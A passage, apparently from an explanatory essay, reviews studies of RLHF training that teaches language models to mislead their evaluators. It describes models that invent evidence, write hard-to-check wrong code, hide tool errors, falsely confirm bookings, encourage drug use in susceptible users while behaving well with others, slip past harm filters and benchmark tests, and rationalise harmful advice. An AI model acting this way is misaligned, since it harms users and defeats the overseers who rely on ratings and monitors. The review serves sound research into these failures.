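| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted as right | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

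The first two rows also show roughly which mistakes became more common. If correctness had stayed exactly level, the rise in approval would equal the extra wrong outputs accepted minus the extra right outputs rejected, and the rise in mistakes would equal the sum of the two. On that assumption, nearly all of the new mistakes in programming were wrong programs that evaluators accepted. With the task-specific reward, evaluators accepting wrong answers accounted for about 11 points of the 15.6-point rise in mistakes, and rejecting right answers accounted for about 5. A policy gets no reward when evaluators reject its right answers, so the arguments in that run had probably become less informative as well as more persuasive.

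Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes when judging the trained model, so the result doesn't depend on a few gullible people. The evaluators also didn't try less hard. Readers used their full three minutes on both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### How the outputs misled

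Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the inventions were more convincing after reinforcement learning. Before it, they were sometimes nonsense or irrelevant to the answer. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even an evaluator who looked them up. Its arguments were also more consistent. Evaluators noticed that the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

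The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all three to five tests an evaluator tried. It used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. It also avoided the kinds of error they looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On one problem, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its tidy structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

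Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. Their probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Training on the right answer

To find out what caused the increase, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with an oracle reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Evaluators judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted more wrong outputs than before, but the increase was much smaller than in the main experiment.

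The tasks and the training method were the same, so most of the effect comes from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning alone. In question answering, the oracle checked only the choice of answer, so training didn't reward persuasive or clear arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In programming, where the whole output had to work, evaluators became more confident and their confidence became more accurate.

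Training a model only to give correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained GPT-4-family models to solve grade-school mathematics problems. Models trained only for correctness became accurate but wrote solutions that people with little time found hard to evaluate. Human opinions did not affect that reward, so the models had no incentive to influence anyone. A rise in human error is therefore weak evidence of influence by itself. The stronger evidence from Wen and colleagues is that people evaluating programs erred almost entirely towards approval.

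### A dispute about the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind the experiment and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The passages were cut so short during training that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model's input left out the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge answers only by how the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

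They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something about the newer model or the prompts must also have mattered. They reran only the Chatbot Arena version. For programming, they found that training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code for reasons unrelated to evaluators.

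Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out by design, because real raters often can't check a long text in the time they have. The original paper hadn't mentioned this. Some raters are in that position, but a developer can easily give a reward model the passage, and few would withhold it from the policy. The 24-point rise in wrong answers that raters accepted is therefore a poor forecast of what would happen in a well-run pipeline.

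The rerun doesn't show that such a pipeline avoids the problem, because no people took part in it. Training can make a model right more often and also more convincing when it is wrong. After the fixes, 28% of answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how many of those a reader would accept. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that standard training on annotators' feedback leads models to do so as much as the original experiment suggested.

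### Later experiments

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar effect with a shopping chatbot. Customers couldn't see a product's features, so they had to ask about them. The team trained one version of Llama 3 on ratings of the conversation and another on ratings made after a simulation of what followed, such as whether the television a customer bought had the resolution they needed. A language model provided the ratings during training, but 200 people took part in the final test.

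| Model trained on | Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | Rating once the outcome was known | Regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two models looked equally good at the point when a product would normally ask for a rating. Asking later reduces *a*, because a false claim about a television no longer helps once the customer knows what they bought. It leaves *k* at 0, because each rating still counts only towards its own conversation.

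Because this remedy simulates outcomes, it avoids much of the conflict with the advice of Farquhar and colleagues to keep real outcomes out of the score. Liang and colleagues can leave the chatbot's words out of the prompt that generates the outcome, so the chatbot can't make a product turn out better by praising it. Real outcomes would be more accurate, but they could also include later effects of the chatbot's influence.

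*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports happier evaluators and less honest language after RLHF. More than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a shopping benchmark, all four tracked kinds of misleading language became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4% for paltering to 10% for weasel words.

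The evidence on invented sources is less clear. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested open models from different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for citations raised it sharply in post-trained models but not in the three original base models. A simple preference model that used only surface features of citations, not whether they existed, preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations. Yet fabrication didn't increase most where the reward-hacking account predicted, and a model that had merely learned to follow instructions might also invent sources when asked for some. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that testing it properly would require changing the reward during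 training. The oracle run did this, though on different tasks.

### When part of the work is out of sight

The evaluators in these experiments could at least see the whole output. A model that uses software tools may do much of its work where no rater is looking. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and rates accordingly. Training then maximises how good the work looks to the rater on average (L) instead of how good it is (T). The rater overrates some work and underrates other work, so

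L − T = average overrating − average underrating

Suppose training produces a policy that looks as good as possible but isn't the best one. It looks better than the best policy but does worse, so L − T is larger. Lang and colleagues prove that overrating must therefore be higher, underrating must be lower, or both, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. They call the increase in overrating deceptive inflation, because the policy gains by making bad work look better than it is. They call the decrease in underrating overjustification, because the policy sacrifices some real value to show off good work.

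Their example is an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. With invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 2, doing nothing is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because the user keeps working with a broken system. Half of all attempts succeed, and every success appears in the log. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failure leaves the log empty. A trusting rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, and so values the result at −0.2.

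| Assistant's policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.2 |

Training on these ratings favors hiding errors. It would favor showing them if the rater thought more than half of empty logs concealed a failure.

But suspicion can cause overjustification. Some programs install without printing anything, so a suspicious rater may think the assistant never tried to install them. The assistant can then get a better rating by printing a long record of every step, even if the rater would rather not read it. The record accurately shows the rater what the assistant did, but it makes the result worse for them.

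Lang and colleagues assume that the rater has fixed preferences and no memory, so lasting influence can't arise in their analysis. Both failures therefore come from immediate influence alone, and they extend to direct preference optimization. In four small simulations, the researchers gave the learning method a correct account of what the rater could see and what the rater believed, and it found the best policy in three cases where ordinary training had missed it. Developers would rarely know a rater's beliefs that precisely.

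### Reward error and misled people

One could object that much of this is reward error rather than influence on a person. Nobody read the outputs while Wen and colleagues were running reinforcement learning. The policy was exploiting mistakes in a fixed reward model, or gaps left by two easy tests, neither of which has beliefs that could be changed.

The objection is correct about lasting influence. A fixed reward model gives a text the same score the thousandth time as the first, whatever the policy has written in between. The distinction also affects the remedy, because a better reward model, such as one that can read the passage, corrects only the errors that raters wouldn't share.

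The distinction matters much less to someone who reads the finished model's answers, because a policy can become better at misleading people by training against something that isn't a person. The programming model trained against two fixed tests, yet its wrong programs also passed tests that the students made up themselves. Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write wrong solutions that a smaller verifier model would accept. The verifier had learned to predict whether solutions were correct, not to imitate human raters, but as training went on, people with limited time also became worse at spotting the errors.

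A developer can tell the two problems apart by showing high-scoring outputs to new raters with the same time and information as the original ones, and then to experts with more of both. If the new raters reject an output, the reward model has incorrectly predicted what raters like. If they accept it but the experts find it wrong, the output misleads people.

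## Independent raters who rotate

Developers can make raters more independent by drawing them from a large pool, so that a model seldom meets the same person twice. They can also have someone outside the conversation judge it, or average several people's ratings of the same response. Projects often combine these practices. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), for example, averaged the ratings that three annotators gave each conversation, none of whom had taken part in it. But the practices work against different kinds of influence, so a developer who adopts only one doesn't get the benefits of the others.

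### A large pool

Rotation lowers p, the chance that a later rating comes from the person whom a response influenced, so it weakens the incentive for lasting influence but not for immediate influence. A long list of raters doesn't guarantee a low p, because a few of them may do most of the work. When raters do unequal shares of the work, p is the sum of the squared shares. Bai and colleagues found that about 20 workers had supplied 80% of their data. If those 20 did equal amounts and a large crowd did the rest, p was about 20 × 0.04² = 0.032, about the same as in a pool of 31 equally busy raters. If raters discuss their work, one persuaded rater may also persuade others, an effect that p doesn't measure.

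### Someone outside the conversation

Kenton and colleagues tentatively suggest a separate evaluator in a single sentence. This suits the kinds of manipulation they list, such as making a person feel guilty or threatening to stop talking to them, because an evaluator who reads the transcript isn't under that pressure and can give the manipulation a low rating. The arrangement weakens immediate influence on the user. It also weakens lasting influence, because the user's later opinions are no longer used in training. However, reading the model's output can still change the evaluator over time.

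Independent raters have weaknesses too. In *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017), the person who had chatted with a bot rated the dialogue, and so did five crowdworkers who had only read it. The chat partners commented mostly on how well the bot cooperated, while the crowdworkers paid more attention to features such as length, spelling and formality. A separate evaluator may therefore be less influenced by a bot's charm but more influenced by polished writing.

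Outsiders also lack information that the user has. *Online vs Offline* (2024) found that outsiders' ratings of empathetic chatbots poorly reflected the experience of the people who had talked to them, and that the outsiders agreed little with one another. It recommends asking the users. But users can be wrong about whether a model helped them. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solving crosswords rated one model as significantly more helpful than the rest, although it significantly improved their accuracy on only one puzzle out of five and made them do worse on another. Outsiders are more useful for rating replies they can check, such as crossword answers, than replies only the user can judge.

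The raters' instructions also matter. The dialogue dataset's outside annotators had to judge each conversation as if they were the user, and an annotator who imagines receiving a compliment may reward it much as the user would.

### Averaging and shared errors

People are inconsistent judges. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is about the rate we would expect if each person had a favorite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

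Averaging scores across raters reduces this kind of noise. It also weakens the incentive to exploit one person's quirks, because a joke that delights one rater in twenty barely moves the average. But averaging can't remove a weakness that the raters share.

Suppose each rater's independent error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and every rater also adds 0.15 to the score of any confidently worded answer. A confidently worded answer that is really 0.1 worse than its rival then scores 0.05 higher on average.

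| Raters per answer | Standard error of the average | Shared pull | Chance that the worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 96% |

The last column assumes normally distributed errors. As the number of raters grows, the worse answer wins more consistently. If the developer records only which answer won and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results, the worse answer's advantage grows from about 0.3 with one rater to 3.2 with a hundred. Averaging the ratings before recording a winner can therefore make a mild shared preference look strong.

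The numbers are invented, but raters do seem to share roughly this preference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined human choices in preference datasets and found a bias against hedged statements. Raters also chose plain statements slightly more often than ones with words that stressed certainty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) offers a hypothesis that fits part of this pattern: people are more likely to believe a claim stated as fact. Reward models have a similar bias. All those tested for *One Bias After Another* (2026) preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

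Some errors that raters share are harmless. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates errors that shift the scores of all responses to a prompt equally from errors that depend on the response. If all the raters score every response too generously by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a shared dislike of hedging changes it, and averaging more raters with that dislike doesn't remove the error.

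Experiments with several reward models or graders show the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that policies exploited reward models' errors less when the models were averaged, especially if the models came from different pre-training runs. Some exploits survived because all the models made similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned school mathematics from a group of model evaluators. The group's reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but with enough training it kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging helps when the reward models are unbiased, and notes that models fine-tuned from the same base may not make independent errors. Human raters' errors may not be independent either, since raters may share instructions,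 deadlines and employers.

### Working conditions as a shared cause

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the common failures of annotation, because hurried annotators may rely on superficial features. If all the raters are hurried, rotating them won't help much.

In their rater-state hypothesis, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from such raters, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. The overall rate of choosing it then rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, however many raters there are. A rise from 50% to 53% gives validation a reward advantage of about 0.12. At a penalty weight of 0.1, this more than triples the optimal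 policy's odds of giving the validating response.

They distinguish this shift from the correlation that shared conditions create among raters' errors. Correlation makes the average less precise without moving it in any particular direction. If 1,000 raters are in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters (1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)).

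None of these figures are measurements. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that would give a model 200 prompts covering traumatic loss, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and strongly its responses validate the user. A pilot would compare three training stages of a small Tülu 3 model. Even if the predicted pattern appeared, researchers would still need records of individual raters or a controlled experiment on them to show that raters' strain had caused it.

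### Two tests of a hidden incentive

Averages can't show whether training will reward a model for changing its raters over time. The most direct experiments on that question used very simple learners instead of language models and people. Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" in which a learner could give up some of its present score to improve later ones, and it passed if it ignored the opportunity.

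In the prediction test, the learner guessed two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But if its guess for one of them exceeded 0.5, the other would be exactly zero in the next round, so a bad guess in one round made the next round easier.

The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner played against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
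|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next by 1, much as flattery can lower one rating and raise the next. The team set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should have maximized only the current reward by defecting, and cooperation counted as a failure.

Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts their learning rates. Each learner still learned only from present rewards, and the reward hadn't changed. Yet large populations often failed the tests, particularly when the replacements were frequent.

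One reason is that selection can cover a longer period than the learning inside it. A learner that cooperates early in an interval is already benefiting by the time selection compares it with the others. To isolate this effect, the team replaced population-based training with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the learners according to their total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only if the interval was longer than one round.

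However, population-based training failed even with intervals of one round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in a better position and earn more than a habitual defector. Selection therefore favors the cooperator, even though it would have earned more by defecting this time.

### A short-sighted learner can fail too

The same correlation can mislead a learner without any selection. Q-learning estimates the average reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With the discount set to zero, it should have learned to defect, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, it failed in ten.

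The mistake came from comparing the wrong averages. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperation therefore looks better, although defecting would earn 0.5 more whichever action it took last.

These failures occurred only from a contrived start, in which the team placed the learner in the cooperative state and gave it an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, it always learned to defect. Once a failure occurred, though, it persisted even in runs of 50,000 steps.

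A reward model trained on pooled user ratings could make the same mistake. Suppose half of a product's users talk to a flattering version and half to a frank one. Flattery lowers each rating by 0.05, but users accustomed to it rate everything 0.1 higher, so flattering replies score 0.05 higher than frank ones in the pooled data. A reward model with no information about the users would learn to favor flattery, and a policy trained on it would flatter even if every episode were a single response. Setting k to 0 therefore hides the incentive only if the learning method separates the effect of a better reply from that of a better-disposed rater, as it does when the same person compares the replies.

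### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that is the closest experimental counterpart to rotating raters. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and each moves to a different copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, the next selection happens before any learner returns to a copy it has changed.

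Swapping worked well in the unit tests. Undesirable behavior fell to nearly the level of plain learners, and none of the 30 runs of Q-learning with swapping ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping works here because the learners compete. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the resulting gain of 1 goes to the next learner, which is a rival. Selection is therefore less likely to copy the learner that cooperated.

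The team also tested swapping on a simulated news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article on a topic always increased their interest in that topic, and users who liked their recommendations came back more often. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict clicks, and population-based training selected the most accurate every ten steps. Selection made the networks accurate sooner and users' interests drift sooner and further. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, those trained with selection caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it.

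In this experiment, context swapping had no significant effect on the drift when Krueger and colleagues combined it with population-based training. They think context swapping was unsuitable because the copies diverged. All 20 copies began with the same users, but one copy's users might come to prefer sport and another's politics, so a recommender that moved between copies faced a different task each time.

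Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the recommender with 100 random seeds. Swapping slowed the drift at first, because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger. They add that swapping also failed because it only weakens the incentive, since each recommender eventually returns to the same copies. Some drift also happens without an incentive. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed its users' interests a little, and an accurate one changed them faster by repeatedly showing people what they already liked.

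Their own method scores a recommender as if its choices had not affected users' interests. The simplest version bases the score on users' initial interests. This reduced drift with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. The method is much harder to apply outside a simulation, because a developer has to estimate how people's preferences would have developed without the model. For language models, a rating from someone who has never used the model is a rough substitute.

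### One model, many raters

Context swapping worked because the benefit of a model's influence went to a rival. Rotating raters does not redirect the benefit when a developer trains a single language model, because the next response a flattered rater reads comes from that same model.

Rotation still makes it hard for training to credit the right response, since other people's ratings fill the credit window. In the earlier example with a thousand raters, flattery gained almost nothing over the next 20 ratings. But over 20,000 ratings, each rater returns about 20 times, and one flattering reply adds 20 × 0.1 = 2 to later ratings, as it did with a single returning user. The incentive exists over that longer period, but rotation keeps training from detecting it as long as nothing in the pipeline compares results over the whole period.

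Many developers make comparisons of this kind when choosing which version of a model to release, as OpenAI did with an A/B test before its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. *Bridging Systems* (2023) describes such tests as one level in an "optimization stack", above the machine learning. The tests act as a second optimizer, much like the selection step in population-based training, and can reward effects that fell outside the credit window of every individual response.

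Suppose a user whom no model has flattered rates a frank reply 0.60. A developer compares a frank version of a model with a flattering one by assigning each user to one version for a week, and each user rates 20 replies. The frank version averages 0.60. The flattering version gets 0.55 for its first reply and 0.65 for each of the other 19, an average of 0.645, so the developer releases it. The number of users doesn't change the result.

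If the developer instead chose a version at random for every reply, both versions would soon be serving the same flattered users. Those users would rate flattering replies 0.65 and frank ones 0.70, so the frank version would win. This design is much closer to context swapping, because each version's influence also benefits its competitor. It works when the influence creates general goodwill, but not when it changes users' tastes in favor of one version's replies.

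*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of selection without model training. The team revised the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, over eight rounds. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and wrote new prompts, clinicians reviewed them, and an A/B test of about 48 hours compared up to three of them with the current prompt. Each user stayed with one prompt throughout a test. The team chose prompts mainly by how many users returned the next day, which a conversation can affect only after it ends. Chaining the results across rounds gave an estimated 29.4% improvement in next-day retention, or 13.2% after correcting for the luck that helps a prompt win its test.

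In the fourth round, a prompt that asked for brevity had acceptable retention, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt. Zhu and colleagues rejected it because of a separate test for sycophancy, and retention alone would not have ruled it out. This doesn't show that sycophancy brought users back. In the next round, a prompt called "Honest over agreeable" raised measured retention by 5.1% and won, which is evidence against a simple link between sycophancy and retention.

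Selecting among versions in this way also optimizes much more weakly than training does. Choosing among at most four prompts eight times can single out at most one sequence of choices in 4⁸, or about 65,000, and noise made many of the choices uncertain. Training adjusts billions of parameters using far more feedback. Selection is therefore unlikely to develop an elaborate way of influencing people from nothing, but one test is enough to release a flattering version that training has already produced.

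## Training on feedback from a product's own users

Training a model on its users' reactions weakens several of the safeguards discussed so far. It still appeals to developers because users, unlike annotators, rate answers for free and are the people the developers hope to please.

Users rate answers about their own lives, so they have a stake in what they hear that an annotator lacks. A man who describes his plan to leave his job for day trading may rate a reply higher for calling the plan bold and well timed. He also knows things an annotator doesn't, such as how much he has saved, so his rating is better informed in some ways, but it is also easier to influence in the moment.

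Users usually see less of what the model did than annotators can. If a chatbot tries to book a table, gets an error, and tells the user that the booking succeeded, the user sees only the confirmation. A developer can show annotators the full log, including the error. The user will learn that the booking failed on arriving at the restaurant, but their thumbs-up will already be in the training data.

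Users may also come back and rate the model again. Whether that raises p, the chance of a repeat rater in the flattery formula, depends on the credit window. If a developer pools ratings from 500 million people, p is close to 0. If it instead adds up rewards along one person's conversation or account, p is 1, however many users the product has. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also make goodwill more valuable, because a user in a good mood can give every reply a thumbs-up, while an annotator comparing two replies still has to pick one.

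Users also reveal personal details, such as a job, a marriage or a fear, while asking for help. The model knows little about most annotators, so it can exploit them only in ways that work on average. A joke that delights one rater in twenty barely raises the average rating if the model tells it to everyone, but a model that can recognize that rater can tell the joke only to them.

### A training loop with simulated users

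Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a training loop of this kind with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model answered these users, and a second language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated each response from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations became thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth became thumbs-down examples, which in most runs meant ten of each from 160 conversations per environment.

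The team then trained the policy on these examples with Kahneman–Tversky optimization. This method resembles direct preference optimization but learns from individual examples labeled good or bad. It suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users rarely rate two answers to the same prompt. The team used the updated policy for the next round of conversations and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

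There were four environments, and in each one the simulated users rewarded something harmful:

| Environment | The simulated user | Responses per conversation | What the policy learned to do | Average rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Leans towards a harmful habit and likes encouragement | 1 | Encourage the habit | 4.30 → 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a booking and can't see that the booking tool has failed | 2 | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed | 2.91 → 8.28 |
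| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | 2 | Play down the risks so that the user goes ahead | 8.35 → 9.50 |
| Political-questions | Hints at a political view and asks for the chatbot's opinion | 1 | Agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.76 → 9.62 |

Some results were extreme. In therapy-talk, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking a little heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained policy called it "a great idea". In action-advice, the policy told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter. In booking-assistance, a tool failed and returned an error message that included an instruction not to give false information, but the policy still said the reservation had succeeded.

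Before training, the policy behaved well in nearly all these situations, apart from some cases in action-advice and a fair amount of political agreement. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, which surprised Williams and colleagues because new behavior can arise only through random variation in the policy's own responses. Small differences between fairly harmless replies were apparently enough to start the process. When a slightly more indulgent reply gets a thumbs-up, training shifts the policy toward it, and the most indulgent replies in the next round go further.

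The result does not seem to depend on the particular model or algorithm. Three sizes of Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. A simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Some of the behavior also spread between environments. The policy trained on action-advice began lying about bookings, although it had never been trained on them, and its average rating in that environment rose from 2.91 before training to 7.68 after.

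### Finding the 2%

In those runs, every user rewarded the harmful behavior. That is hard to believe for therapy-talk, since many people who want to stop gambling would give a low rating to a chatbot that told them to keep going. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two kinds of user. Susceptible users still rewarded encouragement of the harmful behavior, while the rest rewarded sound advice. A short "memory" placed before each conversation described the user's character, such as being independent or easily convinced by the chatbot.

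When only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harm in that group and to behave normally with everyone else. In one comparison, a restaurant owner wrote the same message both times about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The policy helped him look for the causes of his anger when the memory described him as open to feedback, but told him to yell more when it described him as trusting the chatbot completely.

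The ratings show why a small minority was enough. The last column combines each policy's ratings from the two groups in a population where 2% are susceptible:

| Policy | Rating from susceptible users | Rating from other users | Average with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only on susceptible users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

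A policy that encourages every user scores very badly because most users penalize it. Relative to the untrained policy, it gains 4.31 points with each susceptible user and loses 5.37 with each of the others, so it would have a net gain only if more than 55% of users were susceptible. A policy that can tell the two groups apart avoids the loss, so it gains from exploiting susceptible users however few there are. Averaging over many raters therefore protects against individual weaknesses only if the policy has to treat all raters alike.

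How much protection remains depends on how reliably users' words reveal who is susceptible. On these figures, with 2% of users susceptible, a cue would have to be about 61 times as common among susceptible users as among the others before acting on it increased the model's expected reward. A written note that somebody believes whatever the chatbot tells them may well be that strong a cue, but most of what people reveal about themselves is weaker.

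Williams and colleagues tested weaker cues, but with half of the users susceptible, so a cue needed to be only 1.25 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. In one version, the memory differed only in the user's favorite color, and the policy soon learned to treat people who liked red as susceptible. Two other versions had no memory. When the opening messages differed subtly, the policy had trouble telling the groups apart in one turn but did better after a second message. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and often misclassified users. In both versions without memory, about 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were 20% of the others. Policies can therefore pick up arbitrary or faint cues, but nobody has shown that they can find a 2% minority from such cues alone.

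### Two safeguards that backfired

To reduce the harmful behavior, the team mixed established safety datasets, including HH-RLHF, into every round of training, making up as much as three quarters of the data. This had little effect. The safety data consisted of ordinary prompts, and a policy can learn to answer those well while treating susceptible users differently.

The other remedy was to filter the conversations before each update. GPT-4o-mini vetoed any in which the chatbot's behavior seemed harmful, whatever rating the user had given. The team tried basing the vetoes on a plain instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and each left a good deal of harmful behavior.

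In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the policy from inventing successful bookings, but the policy learned to steer people away from booking instead. For example, when the ticket system failed for a user who had worried that *Swan Lake* might be slow, the policy agreed that its pace might not suit everyone and suggested looking at other ballets, without mentioning the error. A user would discover a false booking on arriving at the theater, but one who has lost interest in the ballet may never learn that the policy discouraged them after a booking error. The filter missed this even though its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the tool's messages and that hiding an error was deceptive.

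The filter failed differently in therapy-talk and political-questions. It recognized and removed most of the harmful conversations there, leaving the policy to train only on borderline cases that had passed, but the policy still became consistently harmful. The highest-rated conversations just below the filter's cutoff stayed in the data, and the policy generalized from them to behavior that the filter would have vetoed.

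### Standard tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues expected public tests to expose policies this harmful. They used two sycophancy tests from the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. One measures how far a user's hint changes the answers to quiz questions, and the other measures whether feedback on a piece of work becomes kinder when the user likes it or wrote it. A third test measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse in all three:

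| Policy | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The tests detected some of the harmful behavior, since two of the scores rose when every user was susceptible. But the policy that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model. The policy with added safety data scored much better than the original, although it still encouraged people's addictions. The first safeguard backfired because it improved the scores a developer would check while leaving the behavior largely in place.

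None of these tests includes a user who shows signs of susceptibility, so a policy that misbehaves only with such users would not misbehave in them. A language model judging conversations from the training environments could recognize the harm in therapy-talk and political-questions, but it often missed the subtler steering in the other two environments. Only the developer can run that check, because nobody else has the training conversations.

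Reading the policy's reasoning isn't a reliable check either. In a further experiment, a policy trained with 10% susceptible users wrote out its reasoning before answering, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. With one methamphetamine user, it reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

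### How long the influence lasted

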